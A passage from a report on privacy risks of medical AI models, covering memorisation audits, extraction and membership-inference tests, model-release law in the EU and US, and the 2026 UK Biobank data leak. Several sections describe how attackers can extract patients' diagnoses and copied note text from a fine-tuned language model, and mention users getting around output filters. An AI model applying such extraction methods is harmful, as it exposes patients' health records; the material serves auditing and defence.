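1. Give the model the start of a patient's record and compare its continuation with what really happened.
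2. Remove every code related to a sensitive diagnosis from the prompt and see whether the model still predicts it.
3. Train a second program to find sensitive diagnoses in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent patients.
4. Run a membership inference attack.
5. Change a personal detail, such as age, and see whether a sensitive prediction disappears.
6. Repeat the tests on groups who are easier to identify, such as people with rare diagnoses.

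The model's continuations came closer to the real record as the prompt grew longer, but the best matches were mostly routine blood tests with normal results. Predictions of sensitive diagnoses also improved, with the AUC for mental illness rising from 0.60 when the model was given only a patient's age to 0.72 when it was given the first 50 codes. Neither result proves memorisation, since a good model should predict better when it has more information.

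Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore looked at individual predictions. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, a sound medical inference. In another, the prompt contained little more than a 48-year-old's history of falls, transfer to the emergency department and quick discharge, yet 31% of the model's continuations included alcohol abuse. They flagged cases like this for the fifth test.

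That test assumes that a general pattern will hold for people of similar ages, whereas a memorised record may depend on one exact age. In the two cases shown in detail, the prediction stayed much the same at nearby ages, which suggests general patterns. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because only the age in the prompt changes, and a model could still be reproducing one patient's unusual sequence of codes whatever age it is given.

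The program in the third test did no better than guessing. The membership attack in the fourth, on 10,000 records, showed no significant difference between people in and out of the training data. But that result is an average, and Knolle's results show that an average can hide large differences between individuals. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend checking membership for individuals too.

### Telling a memorised patient from a template

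*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) found far more leakage in a language model. The researchers continued training Qwen3.5-9B, a model with public weights, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients from 192 small American family practices. The notes still contained names, and every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, because the researchers wanted to estimate the worst case.

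They gave the model different amounts of information about a patient, asked it to write a clinical note, and checked whether the note disclosed any of six diagnoses, including depression, HIV and abortion. A model might guess depression from a patient's age and sex, so they ran the same test on similar patients whose notes had not been in the training data. The difference between the two groups shows how much of the disclosure comes from training on a patient's notes. The table gives averages over the six diagnoses.

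| What the attacker knows | AUC for recovering the diagnosis | Gain from the patient being in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, with the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, with the name and some of their medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, date of last visit, doctor and practice location | 0.74 | 0.22 |

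An appointment reminder contains most of the details in the last row, so a relative or a billing clerk might well know them. With these details, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Nearly 96% of the notes the model wrote contained text copied from the patient's real notes, from an average of nearly three visits.

These AUCs cover only the outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, which was about a third of them for abortion and HIV. Outputs indicating that a patient had had an abortion were correct 98% of the time, but half of the women in that test had had one. Only 7.8% of all the training patients had, and among them the same attack would be correct about 80% of the time, which would still be a serious leak.

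Some copied text reveals nothing about a patient, because clinical notes are full of standard phrases such as "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". Ronaghi and colleagues counted text as copied if at least 30 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row matched one of the patient's notes. They traced each passage to its section of the original note, marked standard phrases automatically, and searched the whole training set for the same passage in other patients' notes.

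Template text made up 36% of the copied tokens, and 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, so a simple count of copied text would have greatly overstated the leak. But more than a third of the passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes, which suggests that copying text between visits made memorisation worse. A hospital could remove these repeats before training.

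Most hospitals would remove names before training a model, so an attacker couldn't prompt it with a name. The risk would probably be much lower, although notes can still identify people in other ways. Ronaghi and colleagues also tested the model before the further training that turns it into a chat assistant. That training might suppress copying or make the model more willing to answer intrusive questions. They present their results as evidence that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do.

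In a 2021 study, simple probes of an older model trained on MIMIC notes recovered almost nothing. This doesn't conflict with the other result, since the models, notes and tests all differed, but a clean result from a weak test should offer little reassurance.

### What the attacker must know and what the model reveals

In August 2026, Tonekaboni and colleagues proposed a framework that classifies possible leaks on two axes. The first is how much information about a patient someone needs to trigger the leak, from nothing specific to details linked to one person, such as a scan or a list of medicines. The second is whether the model reveals information that identifies the patient outright or information that someone could link to a patient with more work.

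| Example | What the attacker must know | What the model reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A generator asked for a typical brain scan returns a near-copy of a real one | Nothing about the patient | A scan that somebody might link to the patient |
| A doctor starts a line about a cardiology appointment, and the software completes it with another patient's details | A little clinical context | A name and a phone number |
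| A researcher tests a slide from a known patient on a model trained on breast cancer | The patient's slide | That the patient was in a breast cancer cohort |

The framework helps a hospital decide how strict to be. If anyone can trigger a leak without knowing anything about a patient, the hospital needs to test broadly and strongly limit access. A leak that requires a document only the treating hospital holds matters much less in a public release, though it could still matter inside the hospital.

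Placing a leak on the axes takes judgement. In another example from Tonekaboni and colleagues, a user asks for a note about a woman in her thirties, seen at a named hospital in a given month with certain findings. They class this as needing no patient-specific information, but a user who chose those details based on the woman's social media posts would be targeting her. Listing the facts an attacker would type is safer than relying on the category.

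Language models sometimes produce text very close to a document that was never in their training data, so an auditor who sees a realistic patient note has to compare it with the training records before calling it a leak.

### Checks in secure research environments

Staff of a secure research environment check every result before it leaves, and a trained model counts as a result. For a long time, these environments in the UK let researchers train models but had few means of checking them for release. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) set out what the environments should do at each stage of a project, starting before it begins.

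*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free set of tools for auditing trained models before release. One part warns researchers before training if they choose risky settings, such as a decision tree that allows one patient per leaf. The environment's staff decide which settings count as risky. The same part also detects when a researcher changes the settings after training without retraining the model.

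The other part of the audit simulates attacks on the finished model. Once a model is public, its former holder can't control which attacks people invent, so the tools also estimate a worst case by giving the simulated attacker more information than a real one would have. Another test hides one value in each record and tries to recover it with the model's help. If it correctly fills in smoking status for 12% of the training patients and 4% of new patients, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model reveals more about its training patients than general knowledge would.

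Full attacks can be slow, so Preen and Smith (2025) looked for quicker checks to run first in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*. They tested about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings, and found that settings that were risky on one dataset tended to be risky on the others. Simple rules learned from one set of MIMIC records identified the riskiest fifth of settings on other datasets with 91% to 95% average accuracy, depending on the model type. Calling every setting safe would have scored 80%. Avoiding the risky settings usually reduced model performance only slightly. For one model type on one dataset, it lowered the attack AUC by 0.13 and the model's own AUC by 0.005.

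Researchers also tested models with checks that staff already apply to ordinary statistics, such as requiring every figure to be based on several patients. Models that failed these checks were almost always vulnerable to attack, but many that passed were vulnerable too. These quick checks can therefore justify refusing to release a model but can't show that it is safe.

One of these checks requires at least ten more records than the model has parameters. Every network in Knolle's main experiment would fail it, since 1.5 million weights far exceed the 418,007 records in the largest dataset. The rule is useful for a small regression but can't distinguish safer neural networks from riskier ones.

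The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) in Dundee, which runs a secure environment for Scottish health data, has a working procedure for releasing models, described in its *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. Researchers fill in a form at the start and update it as the project changes. When they ask to take a model out, staff check the researchers' training, the data used, any contracts with outside companies, and the ethics and data protection paperwork. A technical expert then attacks the model with full access to its weights and reports the worst-case figures, and HIC can refuse the release. HIC also treats moving a model between two projects inside the environment as one model leaving and another arriving, which stops one project's data from reaching another unnoticed.

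Attacking the model with full access to its weights is the right test for an open release, because the public will have the same access. HIC's attacker also has the training data to compare against, so the results should, if anything, overestimate the privacy risk.

The rules for the European Health Data Space are less developed. Schlünder and colleagues explain that results must leave in an aggregate, statistical format. A table of survival rates fits that description, but a file of a million model weights may not, even though the regulation lets applicants use the data to train AI. In 2023, participants in a workshop of the earlier TEHDAS project concluded that AI models carry specific privacy risks and need their own methods, according to TEHDAS's *validation report on the proposed services and architecture and infrastructure solutions* (2023). TEHDAS2's *D7.4 Technical, functional and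 security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (2026) sets non-binding minimum requirements for the environments, and the detail is left to the Commission's own rules.

### An audit in order

A hospital that wants to release a model could work through these steps:

1. Write down who will get the model, whether they will get the weights or only its answers, and what they might already know about a patient.
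2. Decide whether being in the training data would itself reveal a diagnosis.
3. Choose the result that would stop the release, before running any tests.
4. Remove repeated text and duplicate scans from the training data. Plant a few invented records, so that a later test can show whether the model reproduces them.
5. Check the settings before training, and avoid a larger model unless it is clearly more accurate.
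6. Run membership tests and score each patient. Report how many patients have very high scores and which groups they belong to, as well as the average.
7. If the model writes notes or continues records, prompt it with each level of knowledge from step 1. Compare the results with similar patients outside the training data, and separate template text from personal details.
8. Repeat the tests with the access that users will have, including the weights if they will be public.
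9. If the model fails, retrain it with fewer weights or with differential privacy for each patient, or keep it in a secure environment. Then test the new version from step 6.

Output filters, which block answers containing names or known records, don't replace step 9. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that the information stays in the weights and that persistent users may get around a filter. Anyone who downloads the weights can also run them without the filter.

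Step 3 is the hardest because there is no agreed threshold. Preen and Smith report that researchers have not agreed on a single measure of risk or an acceptable level of it, and SACRO-ML leaves each environment to set its own limits. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act sets no limit for memorisation or membership inference, and they call for clear, testable criteria for when a leak requires action. *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on data minimisation, pseudonymisation, anonymisation* (Brinkmann, 2026) offers European access bodies a common method for anonymising data, but TEHDAS2 lists harmonised privacy criteria among the unsolved problems.

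Suppose an audit finds an average attack AUC of 0.51 across 65,000 patients, but an AUC above 0.95 for six of them. One hospital might release the model because the average is close to guessing. Another might refuse because the EDPB's draft test of anonymity requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for every patient, and a failed audit could mean the weights are personal data. At present, both hospitals could say they had audited the model properly.

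## Publishing the model: legal status, terms of use and medical-device rules

A hospital that is satisfied with its audit can publish a model in one of three ways. It can keep the weights and run a query service, where outsiders submit a scan or a question and receive an answer. It can post gated weights, which people can download only after giving their names and accepting terms. Or it can post open weights, which anyone can download.

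| Form | What outsiders can do | What the hospital can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Query service | Submit inputs and see answers | Limit queries, correct the model or switch it off |
| Gated weights | Run, probe and retrain the model on their own computers | Refuse new users and ask known users to delete their copies |
| Open weights | The same, without giving a name | Take down its own page |

Even a query service is not fully reversible, because outsiders can train a rival model on the answers they collect and keep it after the hospital shuts the service down. A doctor elsewhere who submits an X-ray is also sending patient data to the hospital that runs the model, so the doctor and the hospital need a contract and a legal ground for the transfer.

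Tonekaboni and colleagues rate downloadable weights as riskier because people can use the weights outside the conditions under which the hospital approved the release. Gated access doesn't prevent this, but it gives the hospital a list of people to warn if somebody finds a leak.

### When the weights are personal data

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model is not always anonymous, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal them.

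A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone obtaining personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training data. This applies both to extracting the data from the weights and to obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident. As with datasets, the assessment covers all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. A model built to return information about the people whose data it was trained on, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

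The Board accepts that regulators may reach different conclusions about whether a model is anonymous when only employees can use it and when it is on a public site, where an unknown number of people can try unknown methods of extracting personal data. The same weights could therefore be anonymous inside a hospital and personal data on an open hub. Output filters protect only against extraction through queries, and the Board wants the assessment to consider direct access to the weights as well.

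The hospital has to supply the evidence. Regulators should look for documentation of who tested the model, when and how, the results, and the ratio of training data to parameters. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the hospital took effective measures, it can find that the hospital has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no one has extracted a patient record from the model.

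The Opinion predates the SRB ruling and the 2026 draft on anonymisation. It refers to the 2014 criteria, but in it the Board tells regulators to use its most recent guidance, so the three newer criteria should replace them. The Opinion also leaves out the special rules for health data. If a hospital's model weights are personal data, the hospital needs an exception for health data to publish them, and so does a European hospital that downloads them. That would make open release very hard to justify.

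Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken a different view in July 2024, arguing that a language model stores no personal data because it breaks text into word fragments and keeps only mathematical relations between them. On this view, downloading a model is not processing personal data, and people's data protection rights cover only the inputs and outputs of the system built on it. Denmark's authority had written in 2023 that a model is not in itself personal data, only the result of processing personal data. The UK Information Commissioner takes a middle position in its guidance on AI, recognising that some models contain training records by design. A support vector machine, for example, keeps the records closest to the boundary between two classes.

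The Hamburg argument is hard to reconcile with the model that reproduced family-practice notes. It is more persuasive for a small classifier that returns one probability, although Knolle's audit shows that some patients are exposed even by such a model. According to TechRepublic, Kathryn Wynn, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the Board's reading would impose burdensome and sometimes impractical duties even where the potential harm to an individual is minimal. Her objection may be fair for many X-ray classifiers, but it is much less so for models that write text.

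### If the training was unlawful

If a hospital trains a model on records without a valid legal ground, a data protection authority can fine it, restrict the processing or order it to delete those records. If they cannot be deleted separately from the rest of the dataset, the authority can order the hospital to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. It may accept retraining instead.

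If the model's weights are still personal data, a second hospital that uses the model is responsible for its own processing and must check appropriately that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The Board expects the hospital to ask where the data came from, whether they were obtained through a breach, and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough when the risk to the training patients is higher. A developer's declaration of compliance under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, counts as evidence but is not conclusive.

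If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use, although regulators could still punish the developer for the training. This protects hospitals that relied on the model in good faith, but patients whose records the developer misused may have no say over the product.

### What a US hospital "knows" about its model

Nobody has settled how Safe Harbor's "actual knowledge" condition applies to a model that reproduces records. Under the US health department's 2012 guidance, actual knowledge means clear and direct knowledge, and merely having heard of studies on re-identification does not count.

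Suppose a hospital removes all 18 identifiers from its notes, trains a note-writing model on them, and finds in an audit that the model reproduces a paragraph about a man hurt in a ferry accident. The audit seems to give the hospital direct knowledge about one patient, which is very different from having read a paper. But the rule was written for a body of information that a hospital hands over, and lawyers could argue about whether a file of weights contains that paragraph before anybody prompts for it. They could also argue about a leak that a user finds a year after release, if the hospital didn't know about it when it released the model.

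This uncertainty gives hospitals a reason not to audit their models. Expert Determination is better suited to a model that generates text, because the expert can assess the weights together with the audit results. If the hospital trained on records that still contained names, it can't rely on Safe Harbor for the training data and has to show that the weights themselves are safe to disclose.

### Rules that come with the training data

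Developers who used a repository's data must also follow its terms. It is unclear how binding MIMIC's rule on derived models is. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) say only that developers "should" share such models on PhysioNet. PhysioNet's current licence for credentialed data (2026) doesn't mention models, but it forbids users to share access to the data. This ban most clearly covers a model's weights when the model can reproduce the data. PhysioNet's 2025 notice on online services also suggests that weights may be covered, because it extends the ban on passing data to third parties to MIMIC's "derivatives".

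NIH restricts the sharing of generative models trained on its controlled-access genomic data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies these models and their parameters as data derivatives. Approved users may build such models if NIH has approved that use, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep the models after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. The notice makes no exception for models that have passed a privacy audit.

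NIH's *NOT-OD-25-118*, a request for public comment, described these limits as a temporary pause until the agency issues further guidance. In December NIH (2025) proposed a wider policy covering all the research it supports. It would require controlled access for personal health data, individual clinical-trial data and images of the head or face, unless participants had explicitly agreed to open sharing or the law provided for it. The proposed requirements contain no rule for generative models. A developer with a model built from NIH genomes should therefore plan on having to delete it.

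### Medical models on public hubs

One team trained four versions of a language model, Clinical-T5, on MIMIC notes and put the weights on PhysioNet under credentialed access because such models can leak sensitive information. Hugging Face's *Clinical-T5 Models* page sends users to PhysioNet for permission and says there is "reasonable evidence" of leakage, especially in the larger versions. PhysioNet's *Clinical BERT Models Trained on Pseudo Re-identified MIMIC-III Notes* (2021) offers seven older models. Their developers had inserted invented identifiers into the notes to test for leaks, and they chose credentialed access even though the tests recovered almost nothing.

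The public release of ETHOS-ARES, a system that estimates hospital patients' risks, includes code and precomputed results but no weights. WorkflowHub's *ETHOS-ARES* page cites the restrictions on MIMIC derivatives as the reason. Withholding the weights protects patients well but makes the results harder to check, because other researchers need MIMIC access and enough computing power to rebuild the model.

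WangLab publishes its ECG model *ecg-fm-preprint* on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. One of its files is called "mimic_iv_ecg_physionet_pretrained", which suggests that the model was trained on MIMIC data. Publishing it doesn't necessarily break PhysioNet's rules, because MIMIC's ECG recordings, unlike its notes, are open to everyone. A hospital can't tell this from the file name, so it has to check the terms of each training dataset.

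Anyone can view the Hugging Face pages for Stanford's health-record models, but users must accept a Stanford data licence and prove that they have completed the research-ethics course that PhysioNet uses. They must also promise not to use the models in experiments that harm people. That promise covers experiments, so on its own it does little to restrict a clinic's use of the models in routine care.

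Carilion Clinic's *CarilionClinic on Hugging Face* sets out the American health system's rules for its Hugging Face page. Staff must never upload identifiers, repositories are private by default, and each release needs a record of the data's origin, the intended use and the limitations. These rules will prevent the release of a spreadsheet of names more reliably than the release of a model that has memorised those names.

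### Licences and the documents to publish

A licence sets out what users may do with a model. Open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow any use, including commercial. Research-only licences exclude commercial or clinical use, and "responsible AI" licences list forbidden uses, such as denying someone insurance. The developer can't grant more than the source data's terms allow, so releasing a model under an MIT licence doesn't remove restrictions that came with its training data.

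Use restrictions can be hard to enforce. It isn't clear that copyright protects a model's weights, which are numbers a computer produced in training. If it doesn't, the restrictions work only as a contract, which may not bind someone who got a copy from a third party. Gating, which requires users to accept the terms before they download the model, helps because the hospital can show who accepted which terms. A common mistake is to describe a model as "for research only" but release it under the MIT licence, which permits clinical use.

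Publishers usually describe a model in a model card, a short document covering its intended uses, the uses it is not meant for, its training data and its performance. The card for a medical model should report results for each hospital and patient group and the findings of the privacy audit. The EDPB also wants organisations that deploy a model to be told about the remaining privacy risks.

The training data need their own description. STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations on documenting and using health datasets. They cover who is in the data, who is missing and why, and how staff recorded attributes such as ethnicity. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, lists what the scientific paper should report, including the source of the data, how the researchers chose the number of patients, how they checked performance across groups,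 and where readers can find the code and the model. Hubs don't require either document, so the hospital has to require them itself.

### When a model becomes a medical device

Whether a model is a research tool or a medical device depends on its intended purpose, so the same weights can be either. In the EU, the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and public statements determine that purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise looks at objective evidence of what the maker intends. A "not for clinical use" disclaimer will therefore do little to keep a model from being treated as a device if the developer claims on the same web page that it will help radiologists find collapsed lungs faster.

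US law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a medical device, mainly software that lets the doctor review the basis of each recommendation. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so an X-ray classifier intended for patient care is a device. The FDA puts software that triages scans in Class II, its middle risk class. To sell such software, a company normally needs FDA clearance, which requires showing that the software is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

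EU device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation authorised to assess products. A hospital does not need this certificate for devices it makes and uses only in-house, but it must meet the general safety requirements, keep a quality system, publish a declaration and justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Great Britain also regulates software with a medical purpose as a device, under separate regulations.

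Leal, Kohan and Yap (2026), in *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness*, count 51 notified bodies for medical devices as of October 2025 and describe a shortage of capacity. A proposed change to the EU rule would move some software to a lower class, so fewer products would need outside assessment. Critics doubt that a lower class would reflect the harm a wrong result can do.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

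An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires outside assessment. The Act also lists other high-risk uses, including triage of emergency patients. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer uses it. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, design the system for human oversight, and test its accuracy and security. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. The Act also covers providers outside the EU when they put a system on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

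Article 10 of the Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the setting and people the system is meant for, and the provider must document their origin and check them for biases. Public datasets make this difficult. For instance, a provider that trained on CheXpert would have to address its male majority, and one that used MIMIC-CXR alone would not have the patients' ages or sexes.

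The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that covers AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in service before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

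The device industry had wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI received an exemption and medical devices did not. Taylor Wessing likewise concludes in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* that both sets of rules apply. The Commission can still remove overlapping duties, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection.

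The new regulation also lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be sufficient. They must pseudonymise the data, delete them afterwards and not share them with other parties. A hospital can therefore use its own patients' sensitive data to check a downloaded model for bias, but it can't use this rule to send those data to the developer.

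The EU AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but only until somebody puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems. A research-only licence doesn't qualify for this exemption because it restricts use. The Act separately exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research, but that exemption ends at the same point.

Someone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known failures and allow access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. A hospital that can't support clinical users should put this prohibition in its model card, since "research only" may be too vague. Weights posted alone are a model, not a complete system, so it's unclear whether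 the duty applies to them.

### A research classifier used for triage

Hospital A, in France, trains a chest X-ray classifier on its own patients. It posts the weights under the Apache licence and writes in the model card that they are for research and that nobody may turn them into a high-risk system. In March 2027 the emergency department of Hospital B, in Germany, connects the model to its scanner. X-rays that may show a collapsed lung now move to the top of the radiologist's list.

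| Area of law | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | No duties while it presents the model only as research | Needs a certified device or must meet the in-house conditions |
| AI Act | No high-risk duties | Provider and deployer, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Data protection, A's patients | Responsible for the training and the release | Responsible for its copy if the weights are personal data |
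| Data protection, B's patients | None | Responsible |

Hospital B's most urgent problem is device law, which already applies. Companies sell software that triages chest X-rays, so B would struggle to show that no equivalent product meets its needs. B also may not count as having "made" a device that it only downloaded. The cautious course is to run the model silently, without reordering the worklist, under a research protocol with ethics approval until B has either bought a certified product or properly justified in-house use.

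B already has to support its staff's AI literacy under the AI Act, but the Act's high-risk rules would apply later. The in-house route needs no notified body, so it may keep the model out of the high-risk category for devices. Even so, the model could still count as an emergency triage system, for which the rules apply earlier, from December 2027. Since B started using the model in March 2027, it would be exempt until it changed the design significantly, which retraining on its own patients might do. If B is a public hospital, it may also have to meet the 2030 deadline.

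If a company packages A's weights as a product, it takes on the duties of manufacturer and provider, and has to document training data it never saw. Because of the warning in the model card, A does not have to help, and without A's help the company may be unable to meet Article 10. It would probably have to pay A for access or train a new model. If A itself advertised the model to emergency departments, A could no longer rely on the research label and would need certification before any hospital used the model on patients.

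In the US, a company selling the same product would need FDA clearance. It is less clear whether a hospital that runs the model only on its own patients would need it, because the premarket notification requirement applies to devices meant for commercial distribution. The software would still be a device, and the hospital would be responsible to its patients if the model gave an urgent scan too low a priority.

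## Responding after release: leaks, misuse and withdrawal

A hospital that has published data or a model still has to respond to leaks, misuse and requests from people who want their data withdrawn. UK Biobank faced all three in 2026, after its participants' records appeared on a Chinese shopping site.

### The UK Biobank listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous emailer, apparently a researcher in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics anyone could already download, but three seemed to offer participants' records. One described tables covering all 500,000 participants, with coded diagnoses.

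In June UK Biobank (2026) published the findings of an investigation led by its board. Staff had posed as buyers to get screenshots from the first seller. UK Biobank gives each research project its own set of participant codes, so the codes in a screenshot can show which project the data came from. The codes led to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. Tongji Hospital gave a similar explanation for another listing, involving a temporary employee. The remaining case is unexplained. Its screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset for sale matched a different project, led from Shanghai.

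The investigation found a weakness in UK Biobank's own platform, although early announcements had given the impression that three institutions had only misused data they held under contract. Since 2024 the platform had blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers export files they had made themselves, such as results, without anyone checking them. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the tables and exported them this way.

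UK Biobank notified the Information Commissioner on 17 April and the government on 20 April. Alibaba then removed the listings and began blocking new ones, and UK Biobank believes that no data were sold. On 23 April a minister told Parliament about the incident, and UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone. Collins promised participants a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports. Researchers were told to expect access again in early May.

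The board's investigators wanted more than a size limit and recommended that the platform stay closed until staff or software could check every file leaving it. UK Biobank then planned a phased reopening from September, but this was also delayed. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins said on 22 October that an outside security firm had cleared the platform, but that the government and the bodies that supply health records still had to approve its return. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a 16 December briefing on the staged reopening. Under the plan in Collins's *UKB-RAP* (2026), researchers can't take out any results at first. Staff will then check a limited number by hand, and an automated system should take over in early 2027.

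The Information Commissioner also opened a criminal enquiry into whether a third party had broken data protection law. Neither that enquiry nor the regulator's questions to UK Biobank appear to have led to a published decision so far.

### Earlier exposures on code-sharing sites

The listings followed years of accidental leaks through published code, which journals often require researchers to share. UK Biobank first found participants' data on a code-sharing site in 2022. It later introduced compulsory training, a tool that checks code before publication and daily automated searches, according to Collins. Digital Health reports that one exposed file held hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants.

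By late April 2026, a privacy researcher posting as Cynddl had counted 110 legal notices asking the code-sharing site GitHub to remove material, in *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*. The notices covered 197 code repositories belonging to 170 developers. According to medConfidential's *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), UK Biobank sends a notice only after it has failed to identify or reach the researcher. If so, the count leaves out leaks where UK Biobank did reach the researcher, and the total is higher. medConfidential's *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* puts the total above 500 and says that UK Biobank admits this figure privately.

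The same article criticises the board's investigation for leaving those leaks out of its scope, for interviewing only seven executives and two participants, all on one day, and for using UK Biobank's own lawyer as secretary. The last two criticisms are fair, given that the review was described as forensic. The investigators did discuss the code-sharing leaks, but as a future risk, and did not say how many there had been.

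### Limited harm or failed trust

UK Biobank argues that de-identification worked. The tables had no names, addresses or NHS numbers, the listings came down within about a week, and UK Biobank still knows of no participant whom a stranger has identified. Most participants seem to have accepted this. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were leaving, and another 109 were undecided. Earlier press coverage of Chinese researchers' access had led 166 to leave.

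The opposing view is that the system depended on trusting approved users, who let other people in. The UK government called the incident an "abuse of the trust" that participants place in researchers. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, welcomed the new export controls because they fix a weakness "that was built on trust". UK Biobank's own monitoring missed the listings, so it might never have known about them without the tip-off. About 700 institutions had also failed to confirm that they had deleted data from finished projects.

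The evidence that harm was limited is incomplete. Sellers advertise on Xianyu but deliver files by other means, such as a cloud drive, so the site may have no record of a sale. One seller gave participants' records to a contractor working for UK Biobank, and another apparently gave a dataset to the Beijing hospital, which was making its own enquiries. Ordinary buyers could presumably have obtained such data too.

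The investigation's chair also wrote that the data contain no indirectly identifying information. The Guardian found a volunteer's records in a test in March, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. medConfidential also argues that the offence under investigation exists only for personal data, so the enquiry makes little sense if the tables were anonymous.

The defence is therefore a reasonable account of the harm so far, but it does not justify the old controls. De-identification makes a leaked file less likely to harm someone, but it does not help anyone recover the file.

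### The case for oversight after approval

Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the case to argue that data holders rely too heavily on checking people before they get access. They want oversight to continue for as long as anyone uses the data, with technical measures such as access logs tied to accountable institutions. They also want data holders to keep explaining themselves to the public. These measures would supplement the initial review.

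UK Biobank already had some oversight of this kind. Institutions filed yearly reports, and staff compared publications with the approved project. But institutions wrote the reports themselves, and a student using a colleague's login would not appear in them. The company that runs the platform flagged unusual downloads, but only after they had happened. Inspecting each file before it leaves the platform is a stronger control because it works even when someone is using another person's login.

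Misuse by people with legitimate access is also common in ordinary care. The ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) counts over 300 reports from health organisations this year of unauthorised access, including cases where staff looked up people they knew.

Continuous oversight costs money and time. UK Biobank estimated that checking every export by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. When it closed the platform, it had to notify 28,582 researchers. Analyses in progress stopped, and users reported that the closure threatened thesis deadlines and funding milestones. Nature's *A data leak shut a top research biobank* (2026) describes protecting biomedical data while keeping them accessible as a continuing challenge.

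The genome sequences give some support for keeping even very sensitive data available. Thousands of researchers could analyse them on the platform, but UK Biobank never let anyone download them, and they don't appear among the data that investigators traced. The Science Media Centre's expert argues that discoveries about cancer, heart disease and dementia depend on large datasets that researchers worldwide can use. If a holder can keep genomes in one place and check what leaves, closing them to most researchers would prevent a lot of research for a fairly small gain in safety.

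### What a data holder can do after a leak

The holder first needs to find the copies and work out who released them. UK Biobank gives every recipient a different set of codes, which makes it possible to trace a copy from a single screenshot. Planting a few invented records in each copy would serve the same purpose. Searches need to cover code-sharing sites, marketplaces and file-sharing services in the languages that likely sellers use, and UK Biobank had to borrow Chinese speakers from another study.

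The fastest way to get a file removed is usually to ask the person who posted it. If that fails, the holder can complain to the website. Many holders use the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, under which a site that removes material promptly after a copyright complaint avoids liability for it. The Act is poorly suited to patient records because US copyright doesn't protect facts. The person who posted the file can object, and the site may then restore it within 14 working days unless the holder sues. Other users may also still have copies of a removed repository.

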